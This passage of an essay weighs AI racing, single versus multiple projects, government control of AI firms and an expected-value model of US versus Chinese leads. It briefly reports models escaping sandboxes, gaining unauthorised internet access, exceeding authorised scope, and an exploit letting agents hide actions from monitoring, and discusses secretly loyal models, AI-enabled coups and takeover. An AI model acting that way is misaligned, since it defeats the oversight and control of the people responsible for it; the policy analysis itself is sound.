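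In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone at Anthropic who took significant responsibility for the change wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, including if others did not make similar commitments. The writer accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter replied that the condition that really mattered had always been whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea. If so, the revision mostly made visible the discretion its leaders already had, though it also removed something outsiders could hold the company to.

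Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require a pause. It can therefore behave better than it has promised to, as it did in November.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice after incidents. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

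OpenAI used the September pause for safety work. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. But in October, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

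Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Acting on test results is better than waiting for an accident. But GPT-6.2 Astra was at the top of the rankings by late November, so the decision set OpenAI back by weeks at most.

Anthropic's summer pause also looks like a reaction to events. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error.

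Meta is a different case because it had no lead. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. A company that is behind has more reason to cut corners, so the delay counts slightly in Meta's favour. But Zuckerberg was also suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was due to safety.

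The clearest case of a company spending a lead is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The post also reports that rivals used the time. However, a company can still use an unreleased model in its own research, so Anthropic gave up more of its commercial lead than of its technical lead. Holding the model back also gave competitors less to copy.

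On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

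Anthropic says it is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety work, after moving dozens earlier. It says it has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may still use it for safety work.

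The six-week delay is the best evidence in 2026 that a leading company will slow down without being forced to. Claude Fable 5.2 had just taken first place on one index, but Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A gap that small falls far short of the clear lead that would have triggered the promise in Anthropic's policy. Its leaders chose to slow down anyway, so their judgement seems to have mattered more than the size of the lead.

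### Doubts about the November delay

Outsiders cannot verify the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, the company had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

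The delay is also only partial. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. On the day of Amodei's announcement, the shares rose 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise suggests that investors did not think the delay would cost much. It does not show that they liked the delay, because an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

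It is too early to tell whether rivals will gain from what Anthropic announced. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile, second-hand account. Google must have trained them before it could react to the announcement, so a rival starting a larger training run in December or January, or hurrying a release, would be better evidence. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, and that proposal was not a promise to speed up.

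### How much time a lead provides

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and Chinese developers seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over the nearest domestic competitor, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic could therefore delay several times as long without falling behind China, but other American companies would catch up sooner.

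Each week of delay also gives up more progress than it used to. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because AI was helping. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a three-month delay did in 2025. If AI speeds up research further, delays will give up even more progress just when the systems become dangerous enough to require them. A leader that is reluctant to delay six weeks now may then be unwilling to delay six months, unless its rivals slow down too.

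Even a leader that spent its whole lead on safety might not have enough time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

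Mowshowitz is more optimistic about the American lead and thinks it is large enough for the country to take reasonable precautions. But he sees no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or why he would find out in time if he were wrong. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

The disagreement with Lifland is mainly about how hard alignment is. If six months of concentrated work would make the first superintelligent systems trustworthy, as Aschenbrenner's plan assumes, a careful leader with a one-year lead could finish it and stay ahead. If the work takes five years, no lead that anyone now expects would be long enough. Who leads would matter much less, because even the most careful leader would run out of time.

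## Whether a concentrated project stays in the hands its advocates had in mind

Even if the favoured actor wins, keeps its lead and has enough time to make its systems safe, its advocates might not like who ends up in charge. Companies get new owners, countries get new presidents, and a project that could dominate the world will attract people who want to take it over.

Picking a leader and keeping it in trusted hands are separate problems, and solving one can make the other worse. In the invented example from earlier, the favoured actor has a 60% chance of leading. If it then has an 80% chance of staying in the hands its advocates trusted, the chance of both is 48%.

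Suppose the government merges the country's AI companies into one project. The chance of leading rises to 70%, but the chance of staying in trusted hands falls to 65%, because there is only one project to capture. The chance of both is 45.5%. If control by the wrong people at home is as bad as the rival leading, the average outcome falls from 68.8 points to 67.3, even though the country is more likely to lead. The merged project would need about a 69% chance of staying in trusted hands to break even.

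### Merging the Western projects

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined such a merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note that they updated in March 2025. They compared one project with several and stated the direction of each effect where they could.

| What changes | Effect of having one project | Why the effect is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
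| Racing among Western developers | Less | Regulation might reduce it anyway, and competition can also reward safety |
| Racing between the US and China | Unclear | Pooled chips would speed up the US, but bureaucracy could slow it and China might speed up too |
| Concentration of power | More | The size depends on the project's design and on how concentrated power would be without it |
| Security against theft | Unclear | One project has more to spend on security but is a more tempting target |

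A merger would remove domestic competitors, though teams inside the project could still race each other. It would also remove some useful competition, which now gives companies reasons to look for flaws in each other's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer systems if customers can tell the difference.

The effect on the contest with China is harder to predict. A longer American lead would leave more room to pause, but China might merge its own projects or try to stop the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. Having fewer independent developers might also mean fewer new ideas. And if the government set up the project to beat China, officials would find it politically hard to pause at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead. Forethought leaves the direction of the effect open, but its best guess is that the race with China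 would intensify.

Concentration of power is the clearest drawback. A single project would have more resources than any one company, and few people outside it would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose misconduct. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to keep up, which gives others access, whereas a monopoly could keep its best systems to itself. The project would also be closer to the government, since the president and other officials could pay more attention to one project than to several.

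To make up for the lack of competition, the project's designers could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access, disclose its capabilities and risk analyses, and forbid it from lobbying or investing in the media. Forethought considers these rules less reliable than competition. A company with competitors loses customers if it stops selling its best products, but a monopoly that did so would only be breaking a rule, which the government could change.

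More projects mean more systems to guard, but the number of employees and buildings grows with total size, so one enormous project could be more exposed than several small ones. The government could also secure several companies, or require them to secure themselves. Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that rivals would try harder to steal them. Merging would therefore protect the weights better against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the skill and would have the strongest motive.

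The verdict is tentative. Hadshar and Davidson think that merging is probably bad overall because it concentrates power, but they are much more confident that nobody should be confident it is good. They list several ways they could be wrong:

- Only a single project might be able to protect its weights well enough.
- Regulators might fail to control racing among several Western companies.
- China might lack the chips to respond, in which case merging would lengthen the American lead.
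- Someone might design a single project that sells its services widely and is hard to seize.
- An AI takeover, or the spread of weapons that could end the world, might be likely enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power.
- A very good single project might be within reach, or the realistic versions of several projects might be bad.
- A merger might be inevitable.

The case for a merger depends heavily on how likely an AI takeover is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who put it at 50%, and believed a single project would substantially reduce the risk, could accept all their worries about power and still favour a merger.

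Forethought's most useful conclusion for someone who cannot choose the leader is that the gap between good and bad versions of a project is larger than the gap between having one project and having several. A single project could be a monopoly run by a few people close to the president, or it could do only the pretraining and safety tests and share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Several projects could waste their safety budgets following poorly targeted rules, or they could need approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. Forethought does not measure these differences, but merging projects seems very unlikely to matter more than whether anyone can stop the people in charge.

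Advocates could win the argument for a merger and still not get the project they wanted, because the officials who carry it out will choose its design and may not be the ones the advocates persuaded.

### How control can change

Control most commonly changes through elections. Aschenbrenner published his case for American leadership in June 2024, when Joe Biden was president. An election five months later would decide which government oversaw the AGI he expected, and he could not know the result. Agency heads can change even sooner.

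An advocate of democracy cannot object in principle to control changing hands, since replacing bad leaders is how democracies correct their mistakes. So the greater danger is that control will pass to someone who cannot be removed.

Nationalisation could transfer control without an election. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It could get one without buying a company. Forethought mentions defence contracts and public-private partnerships, and a government can also threaten to cut off a company's contracts or access to customers. A company that an advocate backed for its principles might then keep its name and staff but no longer decide how customers use its models.

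A company's board or owners can change too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had the legal power to choose the chief executive, dismissed Sam Altman but could not keep him out. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Going public changes the owners more gradually. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) cited a report that Anthropic hoped to raise up to $75 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion to $1.8 trillion. On those figures, new investors would get about 4% of the company, far too little to take it over. But managers considering a long pause would then have to worry about the share price.

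A coup would be much more abrupt. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) is an interview about how advanced AI could let a few people seize a country. Anyone who wants to do that today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the country running. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because troops would not attack the Russian parliament. If AI did the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate.

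Davidson describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. Plotters could subvert an existing army once it relied on AI, a private group could build its own armed forces, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. So a state project, a company and a democratic government could each end up in the wrong hands. Replacing human soldiers with AI would also make it easier for a misaligned system to seize power, because fewer people could stop it.

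AI systems could also be secretly loyal to a few people. During development, someone could train a model to behave normally for its official owner but serve somebody else when it mattered. That person could then leave the company or lose an election and still have the model's loyalty, and the new owner might not know. If AI systems were doing most of the research by then, they might pass the loyalty on to their successors, with fewer human researchers to notice. Forethought thinks hiding such a loyalty would probably be easier in a single project, because fewer independent experts could expose it. Better tests for hidden loyalties would help under any leader.

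### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government fought publicly with Anthropic, a leading AI company, over who decides how its model, Claude, may be used. The Pentagon's version of Claude came with a usage policy that prohibited, among other things, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began demanding in autumn 2025 that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

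On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable, but both were ways of overriding its policy.

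Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed within days. But the Pentagon kept negotiating, and on 4 March a senior official wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that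 Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. The judges did not doubt that the company had "noble intentions", but held that its motives were irrelevant.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, though the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured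 the executive in three major cases.

Someone who favours the United States for its independent courts can take some comfort that a company sued the president's administration and won in one of two courts. But the first final ruling took six months, as long as the pause in Aschenbrenner's plan, and the other case was still open after almost nine. Courts this slow might not restrain anyone while AI is rapidly improving itself.

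### Who controls a model in use

The case also showed how little control a developer has over a model it has delivered. Anthropic's two limits existed only in its contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model in use. To change a delivered model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using.

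This was a problem for the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, and the government eventually dropped its claim that the company had a back door. The appeals court's worry was different. Although the customer controls how it uses the copy it has, the developer decides how the next model is trained, including what it refuses.

In its original memo, the Pentagon also warned that a "black box" could contain hidden biases or back doors. This resembles the worry about secret loyalties, though here the government distrusted the developer. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. If officials cannot tell whether a model has hidden aims, they would have the same problem with a merged project's model, and fewer competing models to compare it with.

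In an October court filing, 17 former national security officials argued that the appeals ruling would let "this and future administrations" punish any company that fell out of favour. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also expected it to discourage companies from adopting safeguards. An advocate might back Anthropic because it refuses some uses, but that refusal is why it lost the Pentagon's business.

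### Switching off the best models

The second dispute started on 12 June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ordered the company to get an export licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and the company blocked everyone from using the models to comply. Amazon had reportedly told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic disputed how serious it was.

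The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side explained what had changed technically. At about the same time, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at a similar government request.

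In February the government wanted fewer restrictions on an Anthropic model, and in June it wanted more. Advocates of caution hope a government will step in when a powerful model looks unsafe, and the June order could be an example. But a government can reduce a company's lead as well as protect it. Critics complained that the order gave Chinese developers nearly three weeks to catch up, and the public knows little about what the delay achieved.

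The government did not take over Anthropic in either dispute. The company kept its weights and its research, did not sign the Pentagon's terms, and was first on a leading index again in November. But the government showed that it could decide who was allowed to use the models, at least for a few weeks. It might try much harder to control a system that could give it a decisive strategic advantage.

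### Why several projects may not be safer

Hadshar and Davidson expect several projects to mean several centres of power. The 2026 disputes only partly support this. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it was a separate company, and a division of a government project could hardly have done the same. But its competitors made the refusal easier to ignore. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over “supply chain risk” designation* reports that OpenAI extended its own Pentagon contract. OpenAI then had to revise wording that would have allowed the uses Anthropic feared, and its head of robotics resigned over the deal. Public criticism and staff who could leave seem to have restrained OpenAI somewhat, but neither stopped the contract.

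Competition could also end in concentration without any merger. If training becomes very expensive, only a few companies may be able to afford it. Forethought replies that high costs make fewer projects likely, but not necessarily only one. Suppose training AGI costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion. Two companies splitting the market would take in $125 billion each and cover their costs, while three would get about $83 billion each and lose money. This assumes that competition does not push prices down. If it did, the market might support only one company.

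A company whose AI improved itself might also pull so far ahead that the others no longer mattered. Forethought thinks that regulators could prevent this with outside oversight and by making the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best. They could also make the leader sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. These rules would work against anyone who wants a single leader, because they are meant to limit its lead. They also require a regulator strong enough to impose them on the most powerful company in the world.

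One objection to having several projects is that weak oversight of many could be worse than strong oversight of one. Inspectors who understand frontier AI are scarce, and a government could keep all of them at a single site. With five companies, the least careful might get the least attention, and any one of them could lose control of a dangerous system. Forethought accepts that regulating several companies well would be hard.

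But a government competent enough to run one project well would probably also regulate several well, and Forethought expects either approach to need the same officials to go well. The choice therefore matters most if the government does a bad job. If officials are merely incompetent, a single project could be safer, because fewer developers could have accidents and they would feel less pressure to cut corners. If officials want power for themselves, several projects are safer, because officials would have to subdue companies that can refuse, sue or warn the public. Forethought's preference for several projects makes sense for people who fear a power grab more than an accident.

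## Comparing the expected value of different leaders

Racing can provoke a rival and speed up its progress, the leader may not spend its lead on safety, and control may pass to the wrong people. Racing could still be right if the favoured leader would be so much better than the alternative that the gain outweighs these costs. A short formula puts both on one scale:

value of racing = p(1 − dF)vF + (1 − p)(1 − dD)vD

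Here p is the chance that the favoured actor leads if it races (written as q in the earlier inequality). dF is the chance of a catastrophe, such as extinction, if the favoured actor leads, and vF is how good the future would be under its lead if no catastrophe happens. dD and vD are the same quantities for the disfavoured actor. A catastrophe has a value of zero.

An adviser then has to compare this value with N, the value of not racing. Let F stand for (1 − dF)vF and D for (1 − dD)vD. The break-even probability, the chance of the favoured actor leading above which racing has the higher expected value, is

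break-even p = (N − D) / (F − D)

The numerator is what the world loses if the disfavoured actor wins a race. The denominator is how much better the outcome is if the favoured actor wins the race instead. The formula works as long as F is larger than D. If N is larger than F, the result is above 1, and racing is a mistake even for an actor that is certain to win.

### A simulation of racing China

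In 2024 a pseudonymous blogger, frustrated with vague arguments about pausing AI, tried to put numbers on the choice facing the United States. The blogger gave each quantity a probability distribution and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from the distributions many times and averages the results. On the blogger's scale, extinction is worth 0, and a future in which an international consortium builds transformative AI without time pressure is worth 1. The distributions had these averages:

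| Who leads | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is none | Overall value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| China, if the US does not race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.722 |

In the simulation, racing scored 0.754 and not racing scored 0.722, which surprised the blogger. The post first prints the racing result under the variable name for not racing, but the arithmetic and a later line show that 0.754 is the result for racing.

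The post gives no break-even probability, but its averages imply one. Racing turns out about 0.08 worse than holding back if China wins, and about 0.13 better if the United States wins. On these figures, the United States should race if its chance of winning is above about 0.38, even if it is more likely to lose than to win.

The result of 0.754 implies that the United States wins about 53% of the simulated races, which is low for a country the blogger believed to be a year ahead. The simulation drew the two countries' dates independently from distributions spanning decades, so a one-year head start made little difference. A reader suggested putting China one year behind in every draw, give or take a year. The United States would then win about 84% of the time, and racing would be worth about 0.82. The blogger later made China's date depend on America's and reported that the results barely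 changed, which is odd, because the reader's version would have changed them a good deal.

Anyone can calculate the averages by hand, but the simulation also shows how much outcomes vary. The blogger let the value of a future fall below zero, meaning worse than extinction. With the chosen distributions, this happens in about 5% of the futures in which China wins a race safely and almost never in the American ones. Even so, outcomes vary more when the United States holds back than when it races.

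### What the example leaves out

Racing adds no danger in this example. If the United States has a 53% chance of winning, the overall chance of catastrophe in a race is 14.7%, against 15% if the United States doesn't compete with China. Racing makes China more dangerous but gives the safer country a chance to win, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Racing has the higher expected value only because the blogger thinks the futures it leads to are better on average.

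Most people who oppose racing believe that it raises the overall risk, so these inputs leave out their main objection. Lowering China's risk without a race from 15% to 10% would account for it. Holding back would then be worth 0.765, the break-even probability would rise to about 0.58, and racing would have the lower expected value. Holding back becomes the better choice once China's risk without a race falls to about 11%, and nobody can estimate that risk to within four percentage points.

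The blogger meant the risk figures to represent a typical reader and did not personally believe them. In the discussion that followed, the blogger put the chance of catastrophe at about 60%, mostly in scenarios with a race, and at about 45% without one. With those figures, the formula gives the opposite result whatever the odds of winning, since even a certain American victory would be worth 0.38, less than the 0.47 for holding back.

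The table shows how far the verdict moves with other changes. The chance of an American win stays at 53% throughout.

| Change to the 2024 figures | Racing | Not racing | Break-even p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.754 | 0.722 | 0.38 |
| China's risk without a race is 10% | 0.754 | 0.765 | 0.58 |
| A racing US is as dangerous as a racing China (20%) | 0.704 | 0.722 | 0.69 |
| All three futures are worth 0.95 if safe | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.50 |
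| Risk is 60% with a race and 45% without | 0.352 | 0.468 | None |

The third row describes a careless leader from the favoured country. If racing pushed America's risk above about 24%, an American victory would be worse than a Chinese lead without a race.

The blogger also compared racing with giving up completely, so that China was certain to lead if the United States did not race. Most people who favor slowing down want something less drastic. If a slower United States kept some chance of leading, and its lead were worth the same 0.855 as after a race, though it would presumably be safer, holding back would be better than racing once that chance exceeded 24%. The American advantage in computing power, which Astral Codex Ten put at ten to one and growing in late 2025, suggests that a moderately slower United States would have a much higher chance than that.

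Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect restraint to make a rival less likely to race. They also point out that a country can hold back and still act to stop an opponent that does race. Both possibilities raise the value of not racing, but the 2024 figures account for them only through a five-point reduction in China's risk.

The blogger tested one alternative, in which the United States gives up racing and tries to persuade China to join the international consortium. The consortium has a 2% risk of catastrophe, so it is worth 0.98. With a 10% chance of success, the alternative is worth 0.748, just below racing, and with a 20% chance it is worth 0.774. The blogger concludes that advocacy is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 20%, but tested only 10% and 20%, and the break-even point is about 12%. The character in the post who argues for racing considers 10% believable and 20% too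 high, so this correction could change that character's mind.

Even 12% may be too strict, because that figure is based on the assumption that a country whose offer fails ends up not racing. If the country could keep racing until the offer succeeded, any chance of success would make the offer worthwhile, provided that racing did not make China less willing to accept.

### How much safer one leader is than another

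The figures for catastrophe are guesses, but there is evidence about which country's developers are more careful. The blogger gave China twice America's risk because the alignment problem seemed to get less attention there. The blogger did not go higher, partly because success may depend mostly on whether the problem is easy and only a little on effort. But if effort matters little, the leaders should have similar risks, and racing should not add much either. With a 15% risk in all three cases, the break-even probability falls to 0.33.

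If effort matters a lot, careful leaders are much safer, but so are leaders under less pressure. In the special case where all the futures would be equally good, the break-even formula shrinks to

break-even p = (dD − dN) / (dD − dF)

where dN is the disfavoured actor's risk without a race. The top line is the risk that racing adds, and the bottom line is the difference between two racing leaders. The blogger's figures are five points and ten points. No study has measured either one. An advocate of racing has to believe that the difference between leaders is considerably larger than the effect of the race on each of them, unless the favoured actor is nearly certain to win.

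OscarD (2025) argues in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* that a lead by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would probably make alignment harder. OscarD, who works on international AI governance and is not American, believes that far fewer people in China understand the danger of misaligned superintelligence. Because the United States is ahead now, a Chinese lead would also probably be narrow, so both countries would race recklessly, whereas an American lead could be long enough for a pause. However, China would probably have merged its developers by then, which would reduce racing among them.

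The argument about narrow leads applies to the United States too, and it does not depend on Chinese leaders being careless. American companies are now usually within a few months of one another, so whichever one leads would also have little time to pause.

The discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI risk, questions the usual American assumption that AGI under the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than AGI under the US government. Contributors who defended the assumption asked where the Chinese equivalents of METR and the government testing institutes were, and whether anyone at a Chinese developer had resigned in protest over safety. Another contributor pointed to a 2024 report by Concordia AI, which describes a Chinese debate on AI safety that sometimes extends to human extinction but is much less prominent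 than the American one.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, came back from a trip to China with a different impression. According to a reader of OscarD's essay, Hinton told an interviewer that he had met a Politburo member who took the danger of an AI takeover very seriously, and that he thought China more likely than the United States to act on it. OscarD was glad to hear it but still thought safety was more prominent in the West. One official's private concern is weak evidence about what a government would do, although the same is true of an American chief executive's essay.

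Tests of released models do not settle the matter. In the jailbreak test that Anthropic cites, which the US testing centre CAISI ran in 2025, DeepSeek did far worse than American models. But in a test by the network company Cisco, cited in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, DeepSeek's R1 failed on all the harmful prompts, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 96% and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 86%. All three did equally badly on chemical and biological requests. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the test and on which American models it includes. These models are also old now, and training a model to refuse criminal requests is a different skill from keeping control of a superintelligence.

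It is harder to judge how each country would handle a dangerous AI system. In the United States a worried employee can go to the press, and courts, voters and non-profit groups can put pressure on a reckless project. China's leaders control the media, and people who favour the United States cite the suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19 as a sign of how Beijing might handle an AI accident. Others reply that autocrats fear any rival power, so they may be quicker than a democracy to restrict an AI system that could become one. They may well be quicker, but only if their subordinates report the problem, and officials in an autocracy often have good reason to hide bad news.

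A contributor to the same discussion observed that there is more variation within the two countries than between them, and that the developer most committed to free software was Chinese. Anyone who asks whether "America" is safer is averaging over several companies that differ greatly.

A real difference in risk between leaders may still not justify a race. Another contributor imagined that the chance of doom was 15% under an American lead and 22% under a Chinese one, and objected to treating that difference as a reason for everyone to help America win. If racing raised the risk under an American lead by seven points, to 22%, the safety advantage would be gone.

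### How good the future would be

The last inputs, vF and vD, are almost entirely matters of judgment. The blogger valued a Chinese-led future after a race at 0.80, not far below America's 0.95, mostly because of doubts about governments in general. The blogger thought most of the future's value depends on settling space after a long period of moral reflection, which nearly any government would manage badly, and saw a 35% chance that the people controlling such AI in the United States would ignore the public and keep the power for themselves. The blogger also did not think ordinary life in China seemed terrible, and would not give up a tenth of a lifetime to avoid it.

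A reader with other moral views could assign these futures very different values. If the two Chinese-led futures were worth 0.30 and 0.35 instead of 0.80 and 0.85, the break-even probability would be only 9%. Someone who thinks permanent autocracy is that bad will want to race at almost any odds, unless racing is much more dangerous than the 2024 figures imply.

#### The case that the difference is large

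OscarD thinks that life in a Chinese-led future might be fairly good for most people. Superintelligence could make central planning work much better than it did under Mao. Rulers whom nobody could overthrow might tolerate more free speech because they would have less to fear from dissidents, though OscarD admits that entrenched autocrats have rarely relaxed their control. OscarD gives today's persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs little weight in the long run because these groups would be a tiny part of an enormous future population. This reasoning is utilitarian and adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. OscarD acknowledges that people who value democracy or human rights for their own sake would judge the same future much more harshly.

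OscarD's main concern is that such a future would stop improving. Over the last few centuries people have extended moral concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and OscarD believes that most of these changes began in the West. A society that allows argument is more likely to discover its remaining moral mistakes. If humanity spreads through space, the difference between a fairly good civilisation and an excellent one could be enormous.

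OscarD blames China's political system rather than its culture, because Taiwan shares much of that culture and does far better on liberalism and pluralism. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* cites supporting research by Christian Welzel. In survey data from 87 countries, 15 of them in Asia, he found that the gap between Asia and the West in support for values such as personal autonomy and free expression disappeared once he controlled for education and access to knowledge.

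Other evidence in the essay is weaker. China came last of 24 countries in charitable giving, at 0.03% of GDP compared with 1.44% in the United States. OscarD puts little weight on this, and a reader explained that many Chinese people expect families or the government to do what charities do elsewhere. OscarD's claim that moral philosophy is stronger in the West rests on what OscarD admits is an impression, and on a preference for Western moral philosophy. OscarD claims no particular expertise on China, and is fairly confident that an American-led future would be better by OscarD's own values but quite uncertain how much better, which the formula requires.

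#### Doubts about the difference

The cryptographer Wei Dai replied that people in the West also hold the moral views OscarD would like least, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment for their behaviour or even their thoughts. He doubted that Western government would survive in its present form once AGI arrived. Groups within the West might break away, each with vast computing power and its own rules, and no outsider could stop the cruel ones. He was torn, but thought he might slightly prefer a future dominated by the CCP, despite his family's history with the party. He considered both futures incredibly risky.

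The only quantitative evidence in the exchange concerned eternal punishment. David Althaus and colleagues had asked people in several countries whether they would create a system that makes deserving people suffer unbearable pain forever. About 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such ideas, compared with 10 to 14% of Americans, although most people in China are atheist or agnostic. If these figures are right, Wei Dai's worry counts against China.

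Wei Dai doubted the data because a quarter of the Chinese respondents in the full sample of 2,980 people had apparently condemned at least 58% of humanity. Althaus answered that this sample included people who had failed attention checks, and that in the filtered sample of just over 1,000, a quarter of the Chinese respondents condemned at least 10%. Wei Dai thought that if so many careless answers came from China, some had probably passed the filter. A co-author replied that someone clicking at random would rarely give the combination of answers that counted as consistent, and that the main result held even without the attention checks.

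The survey is a useful warning against assuming that cruel beliefs are a Western problem. But it is poor evidence about leaders, because a Chinese superintelligence would answer to party officials and an American one to a company or a president, and the survey did not measure their views.

#### Whether today's governments are a guide

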